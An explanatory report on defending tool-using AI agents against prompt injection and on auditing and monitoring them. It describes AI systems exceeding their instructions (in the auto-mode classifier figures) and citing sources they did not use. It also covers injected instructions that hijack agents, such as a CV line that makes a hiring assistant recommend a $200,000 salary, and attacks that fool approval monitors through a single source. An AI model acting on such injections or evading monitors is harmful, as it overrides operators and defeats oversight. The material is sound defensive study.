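|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-max | 46.4% | 29.9% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 28.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% |

PACT and CaMeL stopped all the attacks on these models. But the test had only 27 attacker goals, and the undefended models already resisted 24 to 26 of them, so the security gain comes from only one to three goals. For the other two models, PACT's security is 96.3% in the paper's text but 100% in its results table. PACT's gain in usefulness over CaMeL, 8 to 16 points, is better supported because it comes from 97 tasks.

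The bigger problem is assigning roles and origins correctly. On 20 real MCP tools, PACT's automatic process assigned the correct role 87.1% of the time and the correct origin 77.4% of the time. It chooses the stricter option when unsure, so some errors only block useful work, but others could let an untrusted address through. An operator with a few important tools should probably write the roles by hand. PACT also does not address harmful text in a permitted field, or attacks that make the model call a dangerous tool with harmless-looking values.

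PACE, the system from Li and colleagues, combines provenance tracking with a permission check. Before each call, it looks for a path from untrusted or protected data to an unsafe effect and separately checks whether the user's request authorises that effect. On AgentDojo, PACE reduced attack success with the three models in the earlier table to between 0% and 8.1%, and lowered the share of completed tasks by at most 3 percentage points.

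Much of that success comes from the permission check. In a smaller comparison with Qwen, the researchers switched the parts on and off.

| Set-up on selected AgentDojo cases | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 37.4% | 76.8% |
| Provenance paths only | 0% | 13.6% |
| Permission check only | 0% | 64.6% |
| Complete system | 0% | 67.2% |

Provenance tracking alone blocked nearly all the useful work. On another test, AgentDyn, the path check proposed intervening in 5,842 of 6,647 recorded calls (88%), which shows how far labels spread even in a system from 2026. The complete system stayed useful because it could restore a blocked call when the permission check approved it. PACE's formal guarantee about provenance paths requires blocked calls to stay blocked, so it does not generally cover the version that produced these results.

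PACE also traces protected values by searching for exact copies and standard re-encodings. This search can miss paraphrases, translations and values split across several messages. For example, if the assistant rewrote 62,000 as "a little over sixty thousand", the search might not link the phrase to the staff record.

### Measuring influence

Štorek and colleagues replace the assumption that everything influences everything with a measurement. Their method, GIF, makes small changes to the numbers that represent a passage inside the model, and calculates how much the probabilities of the model's next words shift. The estimated flow from the passage, in bits, is

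½ × Σ log₂(1 + τλᵢ),

where τ is the size of the changes and each λᵢ is the model's sensitivity to changes in one direction. With τ = 1, a passage with a single sensitive direction of strength 3 has a flow of 1 bit, and one of strength 15 has a flow of 2 bits. A passage with no effect on the output has a flow of zero, so its label need not spread.

The main example is a hiring assistant whose instructions require five years' experience in Python and machine learning. An applicant without that experience adds to his CV an instruction to recommend him at a salary of $200,000, and the assistant complies. GIF estimates that 82 bits flow from the injected instruction into the recommendation, compared with 27 from the company's criteria and 16 from the remaining text.

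Across three collections of agent tasks, GIF caught almost all the violations. A detector that flags everything would do the same, so this result alone gives little information about false alarms. The researchers therefore used GIF to select passages for a small model to judge, which improved the small model's score by up to 17% on a measure that penalises missed violations more than false alarms. On AgentDojo, this method used 27% to 37% of the tokens needed by a judge that read the whole run. GIF needs access to a model's internal calculations, which commercial suppliers rarely provide, but measurements on a small open model often carried over to much larger ones.

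GIF's guarantee is narrower than its results suggest. Štorek and colleagues prove that the estimate does not undercount the true flow as the changes become vanishingly small. The proof does not cover large changes, such as replacing "two years" with "ten years" in a CV. A high flow also isn't necessarily wrong, since an applicant's experience should strongly influence a recommendation. The company still has to decide which influences to forbid. GIF is therefore better suited to flagging cases for a person or another model to examine than to deciding by itself whether to release salaries.

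### Rules about how database results are derived

Inside a database, software can trace exactly which records contribute to each result, because the query defines them. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, uses this tracing in a system called Data Flow Control. An administrator specifies the source table, the destination, a condition on the records that contribute to the result, and what to do if the condition fails.

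The group's example is a US tax rule that allows a deduction of only 50% of the cost of a business meal. An access rule cannot enforce this because the agent has to read all the receipts, and the expenses table does not record which entries came from meals. Data Flow Control can check each expense derived from a meal receipt and remove the entry if the amount claimed exceeds 50% of the cost. Another policy stops the agent from inventing expenses by requiring each one to derive from a receipt. The personnel department could similarly allow average salaries to leave the staff database only if at least five people contribute to each average.

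Recording the full derivation of every result could slow processing by a factor of more than 10,000, according to *Agentic Data Environments* (2026). Data Flow Control instead rewrites each query so that the database checks the condition while running it. On standard test queries in five database systems, this added almost no time. In the DAPLab example, a query that took 100 milliseconds took 100.11 with the check.

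The group also asked two frontier models to judge whether queries broke the meal rule. The models were correct at most half the time, and GPT-5.5 reached that level by rejecting every query. The test used one rule and ten queries per setting, so it does not show that models are generally this poor at such judgments. But there is no reason to use a model to check a condition that a database can check exactly.

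These guarantees cover only single queries. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025), an earlier paper on the same system, points out that several queries can together break a policy even if each one complies. For example, a minimum of four people would not have protected the analyst whose salary was the difference between two team totals. The DAPLab researchers are still extending the system to flows between tool calls and across several turns. *Environment Steering* (2026) partly addresses this by recording the agent's activity as database tables and checking its proposed actions against them. When an action breaks a rule, the agent receives an explanation and can try again.

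The recruiting company can sensibly enforce exact rules about salaries in the staff database and use argument rules at the email tool. Neither set of rules can track a salary precisely once a model has read and reworded it, so the company still needs either the cautious labels or a design that keeps salaries away from the model.

### How far companies have deployed it

Microsoft describes several working versions, though most are early. GitHub Copilot CLI, a programming assistant that runs in a text terminal, can track a label for the conversation and check it before calling tools on GitHub's MCP server. This feature is experimental, covers only selected tools, and has to be switched on by the user. The server can also label the files and issues it returns if the user opts in. Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers, includes a security module with hidden variables and a quarantined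 model.

MCP has no standard format for such labels. Microsoft puts them in a general-purpose metadata field, and software that doesn't recognise them can ignore them. It plans to propose an addition to the protocol, and has released a gateway that adds labels to servers that lack them. For each tool, somebody has to describe the structure of its results, write a function that assigns labels to them, and choose or write a policy. This is a lot of work for a company with hundreds of tools. Microsoft suggests using MCP's tool annotations as a shortcut, but this is safe only if the operator trusts the server.

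The account includes no figures on how many customers use these features, how many attacks they have stopped or how often they block legitimate work. It is evidence that labels can be built into real products. The Copilot feature is experimental, which suggests that Microsoft does not yet consider it ready for everyone.

### When an outside document has to determine the next step

Some requests require letting untrusted text influence an action. For example, a recruiter might ask the assistant to read an applicant's reply and do whatever it requires. The applicant may want to move her interview, withdraw or ask a question, so the assistant has to base its action on the reply.

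Constrained extraction can handle this if the company knows the options in advance. The isolated model chooses one of the three, and fixed code applies the choice only to the sender's own application, so the applicant can influence the action only in ways she has a right to. If she instead replies "please follow the steps in the attached form", no short list will cover the possible steps. Costa and colleagues found several such banking tasks in AgentDojo, where the agent has to read a file and act on it, and FIDES blocked many of them as intended. They classified the next step as depending on what the agent read in 44% of banking tasks and 43% of Slack tasks, but only 5% of office tasks. A company whose work resembles the banking tasks will need approvals much more often than one whose work resembles the office tasks.

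### Wrong labels

If a label is wrong, a check that relies on it will give the wrong answer every time. GitHub's server labels everything from a private repository as private and trusted, according to Microsoft. This is a reasonable default, but an employee may have pasted a stranger's text into a private file. An instruction in that text would count as trusted, and a policy that relies on the label would let it influence actions. The same could happen at the recruiting company if someone copied a passage from an applicant's letter into the notes field of the staff database.

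Stanley and colleagues address two other causes of wrong labels. An agent might store a social security number under the name "date of birth", which would make the system check the wrong permission. GAAP therefore keeps private items in a separate store and asks the user to confirm the name and value of each. Labels can also disappear when data passes through an outside service. If the assistant sends an application to the scoring vendor, the vendor's explanation of the score may quote from the application but arrives as a new document with no link to it. GAAP logs what each service has received and treats anything the service returns as possibly containing that data. This is safe but adds to label spread, since a vendor that has received a thousand applications could return any of them.

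### What a choice reveals

Suppose the assistant sends an applicant one of two public standard letters, depending on whether her requested pay is above the team's highest salary. Neither letter contains a salary, so the text passes the check, but if she knows how the company uses the letters, she learns whether her request was above that salary.

This is the gap between explicit secrecy and non-interference. Repeated choices reveal more, as repeated questions to the yes-or-no salary tool do, and the company can limit them in the same way. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tool that looks for this kind of influence on decisions, copied content, and tainted data that an agent reuses later. It works on records of finished runs, so it can help the company find such a leak but cannot stop the first one.

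### Correct labels on false or biased data

Provenance tracking does not check whether data is accurate. The staff database may list an employee in a team she left last year. The record is still correctly labeled as trusted, because the personnel department controls it and is allowed to influence the assistant's actions. Every value derived from the record also counts as trusted, so the assistant sends the application to the wrong manager without breaking a rule. Similarly, Data Flow Control can require every expense to derive from a receipt, but the receipt may be forged.

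Provenance labels do not detect bias either. If the scoring service gives older applicants lower scores, a label can correctly record each score's vendor, date and permitted readers without showing that the scores are unfair. Treating the vendor as untrusted would stop its scores from triggering actions automatically, but recruiters would still read them. Data labeled untrusted is not necessarily unreliable. An applicant's letter would carry that label, but it is usually the best evidence of why she wants the job.

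Derivation records become useful once somebody discovers the error by other means. If the company learns in June that the vendor's scores have been biased since March, it can look up every recommendation that used a score from that period and review only those applications again. This requires the company to have kept the records after each run ended, and the records must include scores that the model read but never quoted.

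## Auditing a system whose parts belong to different organisations

In an audit, someone compares how a system has behaved with a stated rule and reports the findings. Live enforcement, such as permissions and labels, can stop a tool call while the system is running. An audit usually comes too late for that, but an auditor can compare thousands of runs, use facts that nobody had at the time, and look for problems that the operator never wrote a rule about. The equal treatment rule depends on comparing runs in this way.

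### What a trace has to contain

Suppose the recruiting assistant sends an application to the outside scoring service, which returns 31 out of 100. The assistant recommends rejection, a recruiter approves, and the system sends the letter. Three months later the applicant asks why. To reconstruct the decision, an auditor needs a trace with these items:

- the version of the model, its settings, and the system prompt and tool descriptions in use that day
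- the recruiter's request and the application as the model received it
- every query and the exact content that came back, including pages and records that the answer never mentioned
- the arguments of every tool call, including what the assistant sent for scoring
- the policy engine's decision on each call, and the version of the policy it applied
- the approval, with the person's name, the time and what was on her screen
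- the final recommendation and the letter

An auditor needs the content of a web page as well as its address, because the page can change after the assistant reads it. The arguments in each tool call are just as important, because only they would show whether the assistant left a qualification out of a summary it sent for scoring.

Even a complete trace only lists events. It can show that the model received the score before recommending rejection, but not that the score caused the recommendation or was a good reason for it. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a review of 71 works on the subject, treats causing and supporting as separate relations. For example, an outdated note in the staff database could cause a rejection without supporting it.

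The survey also grades links by how they came to exist. The software running the agent can log directly that the model received a page, but a person or another model has to infer afterwards whether the page supports a sentence. The weakest links are those the agent reports itself, such as a citation or an explanation of its reasoning, since a model can cite a passage it did not use. An auditor who asks the assistant why it rejected someone therefore gets a newly written explanation, which is not evidence of what happened in March.

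Traces also need protection against later changes, because the organisation that keeps them is often the one being audited. None of the system descriptions in the survey showed that traces had such protection, although the survey was not exhaustive. One method is to add to each record a hash of the previous one and deposit the latest hash with an outsider every day. Altering an old record would then break the chain, but the chain would not reveal an event that the operator never recorded.

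### Who holds the records of one rejection

| Record | Who has it | What an auditor may find missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | The operator knows the name; the model's supplier has the weights | The version itself, if the supplier has withdrawn it |
| Prompt, tool descriptions and policies | The operator, though the vendor wrote the scoring tool's description | Earlier editions |
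| Data sent for scoring, and the score | The operator and the scoring vendor | The operator's copy, if it logged only that a call took place |
| Scoring method, its version and bias tests | The scoring vendor | Anything the contract does not give the operator |
| Staff record | The personnel department | The record as it stood that day |
| Search terms and web pages | The search supplier and the pages' owners | The text that the model received |
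| Policy decisions | The operator | Calls that ran on a supplier's server, outside the policy engine |
| Approval | The operator | Whether the recruiter read the application |
| Age, ethnic origin or disability | The applicant | Often all of it |

The operator can fill most of these gaps by saving more records. But unless the vendor agrees to help, the operator cannot find out how the vendor arrived at 31, which may have decided the case. The last row is a different problem, because a company that never asks applicants their age has less data to misuse but cannot count how many older applicants it rejected.

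### Checking claims against their sources

The simplest way to audit an answer is to divide it into separate claims, find the stored passage behind each, and judge whether the passage supports the claim. No single passage can support a claim that something is absent, so if the assistant wrote that an applicant had never managed a team, the auditor would read the whole application.

Citations speed this up but are unreliable. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), people checked answers from four commercial search assistants. Citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported their sentence. The figures differ because a sentence may have no citation, or one that supports only part of what it claims. SourceCheckup, a 2025 evaluation of medical answers, found that about 30% of statements from GPT-4o with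 web search lacked support in the cited sources, and that nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. The systems tested are now old, and neither study covered recruiting. An operator should check a sample of its own assistant's citations before letting reviewers rely on them.

This method needs a copy of each source from the time of the run, or the auditor may blame the assistant for a page that someone edited later. The assistant's output also varies randomly, so checking one answer does not verify the next answer to the same question. If a vendor keeps its methods confidential, the auditor can trace a claim only as far as what the vendor returned. "The applicant scored 31" is fully supported if the vendor returned 31, however the vendor calculated it.

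### Changing one attribute

The earlier suggestion to send the scoring vendor identical applications under different names is a paired test, and an auditor can use the same method for other attributes. It comes closer to testing the equal treatment rule than reading traces does, because the auditor invents both applicants and gives them the same merit.

Chance alone can easily produce different outcomes. Suppose the assistant recommends a certain application in 60% of runs, whatever name is on it. Two runs will then disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), so one pair with different outcomes is almost no evidence of bias. The auditor has to repeat the test and compare frequencies. Using many different applications is better than repeating one, since bias might appear only for certain jobs or careers.

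Live web pages may also change between the two tests in a pair. Using stored pages solves this but leaves the search service untested. A vendor may refuse invented applications, or may have updated its scoring model since the decisions under review.

Changing one attribute also leaves the attributes that usually accompany it unchanged. An older applicant usually has an earlier graduation date and a longer work history. If the auditor changes only the stated age, a scoring service that penalises early graduation dates will pass the audit. If the auditor also changes the dates and work history, the applications no longer show equal experience, and someone has to decide how much of the difference in score is justified.

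### Replaying a run with one source changed

In a replay, the auditor reruns the same model on the inputs and tool results from a stored trace, after removing or replacing one of them. For the rejected applicant, the auditor could run the case 20 times with the score of 31 and 20 times with a score of 60. If the assistant recommends rejection in 18 runs with the lower score and 5 with the higher one, the score clearly influences the recommendation. The company then decides whether the score should have that much influence.

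A negative result is harder to interpret. Suppose the staff database also contains a note that the applicant left after a poor review, and either the note or the score is enough for the assistant to recommend rejection. Removing one at a time doesn't change the recommendation, so an auditor might conclude that neither mattered. Removing both would show that they did, but the number of combinations to test doubles with every added source.

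Replacing a source usually makes a cleaner test than removing it. If the source that supplies a score is removed, the assistant may search for other information, and the trace of the original run has no stored result for that search. The auditor could let the search run, which brings in current web results, or return an error, which the original run didn't contain. Both options introduce a second change to the test.

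The method also fails if the model's supplier has retired the version that made the decision, because the auditor would be testing its successor. An operator can replay its own assistant with a different score but cannot replay the vendor's calculation. A vendor unwilling to disclose its method could keep old versions available and rerun selected applications on request, which would let an auditor answer many questions.

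### How many cases a claim of bias needs

Suppose the company selects 30% of applicants in one group for interview and 25% in another. To find out whether such a gap is more than chance, the auditor first chooses an acceptable risk of error. By convention, a test at the 5% level raises a false alarm in 5% of cases when the true rates are equal, and a test with 80% power detects a real gap of the stated size in 80% of cases. The number of applicants needed in each group is approximately

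n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the selection rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution for the chosen level and power. With 30% and 25%,

n ≈ 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.1875) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250.

The auditor therefore needs about 2,500 applicants in all. If the second rate were 20%, about 290 applicants per group would be enough, but a rate of 28% would require more than 8,000 per group.

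A handful of traces is too few to reliably detect a gap between groups. If an auditor reviews ten randomly chosen applicants from each group, the group with the lower true rate will do at least as well as the other about half the time. Even an auditor who reviewed every applicant for a vacancy, with 100 in each group, would detect the gap only about one time in eight. Finding no gap in a small audit is therefore very weak evidence of fairness. A single trace can still prove a particular breach, for example if the assistant wrote that an applicant was too old for the job.

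Paired tests need fewer cases because each application serves as its own comparison. If changing the name turns a recommendation into a rejection in 7% of pairs and does the reverse in 2%, the net gap is again five points, but about 280 pairs are enough to detect it. However, paired tests measure only the effect of the attribute the auditor changed, while the larger unpaired sample covers the whole process with real applicants, including differences in what the web contains about them.

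The count also can't show why a gap exists. One group may have had more applicants with the required licence, so the company has to record qualifications as well as outcomes. It should also decide in advance which groups to compare, because four independent comparisons at the 5% level, for example by age, sex, ethnic origin and disability, will produce at least one false alarm about 19% of the time.

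### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU AI Act classes software for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates as high-risk. Most duties fall on the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. The deployer, which uses the system, has fewer duties. The scoring vendor is the provider of its own service, and the recruiting company is a deployer of it. The company may also be a provider, because under Article 25 anyone who takes a system that was not high-risk, such as a general assistant, and changes its intended purpose to a high-risk one, such as screening applicants, becomes a provider.

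| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Design the system to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor its operation |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months |
| 25 | Provider and its suppliers | Agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that a supplier of tools or components will give |
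| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and inform applicants that it is using the system |

Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the six-month minimum.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for recruitment systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as machinery, the new date is 2 August 2028. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect in July. In December 2026, a recruiting company has about a year to obtain what it needs from its suppliers, though data-protection and discrimination law already apply to it.

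Compliance with the EU AI Act does not guarantee a usable trace. Article 12 sets out the purposes of logs but lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by face or other biometric features. A recruitment log could arguably serve those purposes without recording the exact text of each web page the system used. Articles 19 and 26 cover only the logs each organisation controls, so the records of one candidate's rejection can lawfully remain divided between several organisations.

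Article 25 is meant to close that gap, but it has limits. The written agreement is between the provider of the high-risk system and its suppliers, so a company that is only a deployer has to negotiate its own terms. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model. If the company turned a general assistant into a recruiting tool, the assistant's original provider normally has to help by supplying information, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. The article also protects trade secrets, so the parties may dispute how much a scoring vendor must reveal.

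Six months may also be too short to collect enough data for the statistics. A company that fills one vacancy a month, with 200 applicants each time, receives 2,400 applications a year. Even if the applicants split equally into two groups, it would need slightly more than a year to reach 1,250 in each.

### Mobley v. Workday

In the United States, much of the argument about vendors concerns one unfinished lawsuit, which Derek Mobley filed in 2023 against Workday, a supplier of personnel software. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform without success, and that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Three more people have joined as named plaintiffs. Workday denies the claims and told ITPro, in *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring process".

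The most important ruling on vendors is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Federal discrimination law covers an employer's agents, and the order holds that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate to it a traditional function such as rejecting candidates, whether a person or software performs that function. The supplier of a spreadsheet or an email service is not an agent, even if an employer uses the product to discriminate, because the supplier takes no part in choosing whom to hire. By this reasoning, the recruiting company's email supplier would face little risk of liability, while the risk to its scoring vendor would depend on how far the score decides which candidates advance.

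At that stage, a judge has to assume the plaintiff's factual claims are true. The order therefore decides that such a case can proceed, without finding that Workday rejected anyone.

| Question | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Can a hiring-software vendor be liable as an employer's agent? | The trial court has said yes |
| Did Workday act as one? | Alleged; the court found the claim plausible |
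| Is Workday an employment agency? | The court dismissed this claim |
| Did Workday discriminate on purpose? | The court dismissed this claim, but it can return if evidence emerges |
| Do the tools disadvantage protected groups? | Alleged; no court has decided |
| Can the applicants sue as a group? | Provisionally yes for age; a full decision is pending |

The claims about disadvantage rely on disparate impact, the doctrine that a practice can be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group, whatever its purpose. Courts disagree about whether job applicants can use this doctrine in federal age cases. The trial court says they can, while Workday relies on contrary decisions by two federal appeals courts elsewhere, according to HR Dive. In July the judge refused to let Workday appeal this point before the case ends, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

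In June 2026 the judge also allowed claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that a vendor can be liable under that law for its own conduct, even if its customers haven't first been found liable. One surviving claim is that such tools infer poor health from signs such as medical leave. A paired test that changed only a stated disability would miss that inference.

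The evidence in the case is spread across organisations, much like the records of the recruiting company's rejection. In May 2026 the plaintiffs asked for Workday's bias-testing data and its customers' applicant data, and a magistrate judge refused both requests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the testing data was privileged because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice. Workday had no right to obtain the applicant data from its customers on demand, though some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. The judge did order Workday to produce the reports on its own workforce that it had submitted to the federal government, because it uses the same tools itself.

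Workday's filings of 10 November show the effects. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday points out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained does not contain it. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and Workday argues that, for most of them, there is no evidence that its AI features scored them. The missing evidence may mean that they were not scored, but it may equally reflect who kept which records. The filings do not establish whether the software scored any particular applicant.

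Workday also argues that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not. This comparison resembles a replay with the source removed, but it is much weaker because people who join such a lawsuit mostly did not get the job. Their outcomes would look alike even if the features made rejection more likely. A proper comparison needs the selection rates of all applicants at both sets of employers.

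The plaintiffs' evidence also had gaps at the start. Mobley received one rejection at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after applying. Based on that timing, the number of rejections and the alleged bias in the training data, the judge found it plausible that software had rejected him for something other than his qualifications. An auditor would treat the timing only as a reason to look at the trace, since a simple rule about a required licence can reject an applicant just as quickly.

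The judge will hear both sides on the group claims on 9 March 2027. The earlier, provisional approval of the age group is little guide to the outcome because it met only what Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls a "low bar". According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the plaintiffs say that one screening design serves all customers and that its effects can be judged once for everyone. Workday replies that different companies built the tools and that each customer configures them.

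### How much to record

The discovery ruling gives vendors a reason to run their bias tests through lawyers, and Maatman and colleagues recommend that companies do so. This may be good advice for a defendant, but it lets a vendor advertise its testing while keeping the results confidential. An operator that wants to rely on those tests has to secure the right to see the results before it signs the contract. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) suggests negotiating access to scoring data and test results, as well as the vendor's duties in any lawsuit. It also warns that a plaintiff or agency may infer adverse impact if an employer fails to keep data on it.

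Privacy is the strongest argument against keeping everything. A trace that records exactly what every tool returned includes any salary the model read, and anyone who can open the trace can see it. The company could store a reference and a hash instead of the staff record, but that works only if the database keeps old versions. It could also encrypt the contents of traces and let an auditor open only the cases under review.

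Group data, such as age or ethnic origin, needs to be collected separately. Applicants can give it voluntarily on a form that neither the assistant nor the recruiter receives, and an analyst can join the answers to the outcomes later. Some applicants will decline, and if their outcomes differ from everyone else's, comparisons between groups will be misleading. Estimating age from graduation dates avoids the form but introduces errors, and the company has to infer something the applicant chose not to disclose.

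Vendors can protect their trade secrets with less secrecy than they may claim to need, because an auditor seldom needs the scoring model itself. The auditor can run both paired tests and replays if the vendor attaches a version number to every score, accepts test applications and promises to keep old versions running. If even the test results are sensitive, an independent auditor can examine them under a duty of confidence and report only the conclusions, though the operator then has to trust the auditor's choice of tests.

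Reviewing traces takes far more effort than storing them. At one megabyte of text per application, 2,500 applications occupy 2.5 gigabytes, but if each trace takes 15 minutes to review, reviewing them all takes 625 hours. It therefore makes sense to keep a small table of outcomes, qualifications and group data for the statistics, and to open full traces only for complaints, a random sample and cases identified from the statistics. The table should cover at least the period needed to reach a meaningful sample.

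## Independent checks: approvals, monitors and separated duties

An audit depends on a record that the audited system cannot rewrite. Similarly, an approval adds nothing if the software that requests it can also grant it. In a tool-using AI system, checks and balances divide power so that no single part can propose an action, approve it and alter the record.

Clark and Wilson (1987) brought this idea from bookkeeping into computer security in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. They argued that military systems mainly protect secrets, while businesses mainly need to prevent fraud and error, which they do partly through separation of duty. In their purchasing example, different employees authorise the order, record the arrival of the goods, record the invoice and authorise the payment. Anyone who wants the company to pay for goods that never arrived therefore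 needs accomplices.

A dynamic policy separates duties by transaction rather than by job title. Two clerks may each enter and approve payments, but neither may approve a payment she entered. Nash and Poland, replying to Clark and Wilson, reported that businesses use dynamic policies and that software can enforce them efficiently.

The recruiting company could divide the roles like this:

| Role | Who has it | What they must not be able to do |
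|---|---|---|
| Proposer | The model | Approve its own tool calls, create a review number or edit the trace |
| Approver | The policy engine for routine calls, a recruiter for rejections | Change a call after approving it, or edit the trace |
| Source owner | The personnel department | Approve rejections or edit the trace |
| Auditor | Someone outside the recruiting and AI teams | Propose or approve anything |

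The personnel department's limit on access applies no matter who approves a call. If the recruiter tells the assistant to reject an applicant and then approves the email, she has both proposed and approved the rejection, so a dynamic policy would send the case to a colleague. The AI team may also hold too much power if it both writes the policy engine's rules and stores the logs. In the ServiceNow attack, one agent called in a more capable one with no separate approver between them.

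### When a second check adds protection

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of violations, and either can block a call. A violation gets through only if both miss it. If m is the miss rate of each check and r is the correlation between their misses, the chance of that is

m² + r × m(1 − m).

If two checks each miss 10% of violations and their misses are independent (r = 0), 1% of violations get past both. If the correlation is 0.3, the share rises to 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 3.7%. If the checks always fail together, it is 10%, and the second check adds nothing. An operator therefore needs to know how often the second check catches what the first one missed, which can't be calculated from its overall accuracy alone.

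Models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. The researchers also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the ratings with human ones. The correlation between the errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies was about 0.65. This figure may be too high, because a mistaken human rating makes both models look wrong in the same direction. In both tests, more accurate models had more similar errors.

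Adding more models does not necessarily improve accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote did not always select the correct answer.

Similarity also affects how one model grades another. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that all nine judge models gave higher scores to models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model's answers as 71% correct and a larger Llama model's as 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate. Buying the monitor from another supplier probably reduces this problem, but an operator should still measure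 how often the monitor and the model it checks fail on the same cases.

### Monitors that read the same document

Two models with unrelated training can still fail together if they read the same false document. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, tested this with twelve monitors that approved or blocked payments. He ran four small models on each of three sources: the invoice email, the company's record of the supplier, and the supplier's web portal. Every attack that reliably got monitors to approve a fraudulent payment worked through one source and fooled only the monitors that read that source.

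Zanolini therefore proposes counting sources instead of votes, so a payment goes through only if the monitors approving it have read at least two different sources. On new data, this rule was as safe as the best vote-counting rule and blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4%. But it failed his worst-case test, where one attack made so many monitors refuse a correct payment that the remaining approvers had all read the same source. Adding fixed code that compared the payment with the supplier's record solved this for the attacks he tested, since persuasive text has no effect on such code.

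The study is a single-author preprint based on invented payments, each with a correct amount and account number. In recruitment, the company could check a claimed licence against both the application and the licensing body's register. But it has no second record of whether an applicant would be a good analyst, and a monitor that rereads the application mostly repeats the first model's work.

An operator can also withhold untrusted text from the monitor. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. Text injected into a tool result therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and the agent's explanations can't sway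 its decision. But the classifier may be unable to tell whether the agent looked up an identifier or made it up. Anthropic also built the classifier on one of its own models, so it may miss the same problems the agent does.

A separate detector scans tool results for injected instructions before the agent reads them. Testers who adapt their attacks to the detector can generally find some that it misses, so an operator should expect it to reduce successful attacks but not prevent them all.

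### Most alarms can be false even with a good monitor

Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 tool calls, 1% of which break a rule. It detects 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of permitted calls.

- True alerts: 90% of 10 violations = 9
- False alarms: 5% of 990 permitted calls ≈ 50

That makes about 59 alerts, of which only nine, or about 15%, are real violations. Reviewing them all at four minutes each takes almost four hours. If only one call in 1,000 broke a rule, fewer than 2% of the alerts would be real.

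A second check can make this worse. If two independent monitors like this one can each block a call, they miss only 1% of violations but wrongly block about 97 of the 990 permitted calls. If a call is blocked only when both monitors flag it, they wrongly block only two or three permitted calls but miss 19% of violations. The operator has to choose based on whether a missed violation or an unnecessary interruption does more harm.

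Anthropic's classifier resembles the arrangement in which both must agree, because a slower second stage reconsiders only the calls that a fast first stage flags as suspicious. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, adding the second stage cut the share wrongly flagged from 8.5% to 0.4%. It also raised the share of violations missed from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure comes from only 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent.

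Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a harder test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The attacks were designed to expose the classifier's weaknesses, so neither figure is an estimate of its miss rate in ordinary use.

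### What people do with permission requests

Many systems pass difficult cases to a person, which helps only if that person examines them. According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests (an earlier figure was 93%). These rates alone do not prove carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work, perhaps because a plan is easier to understand than a single command, or because people have more opinions about plans.

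Anthropic also paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. During each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, a decline known as approval fatigue.

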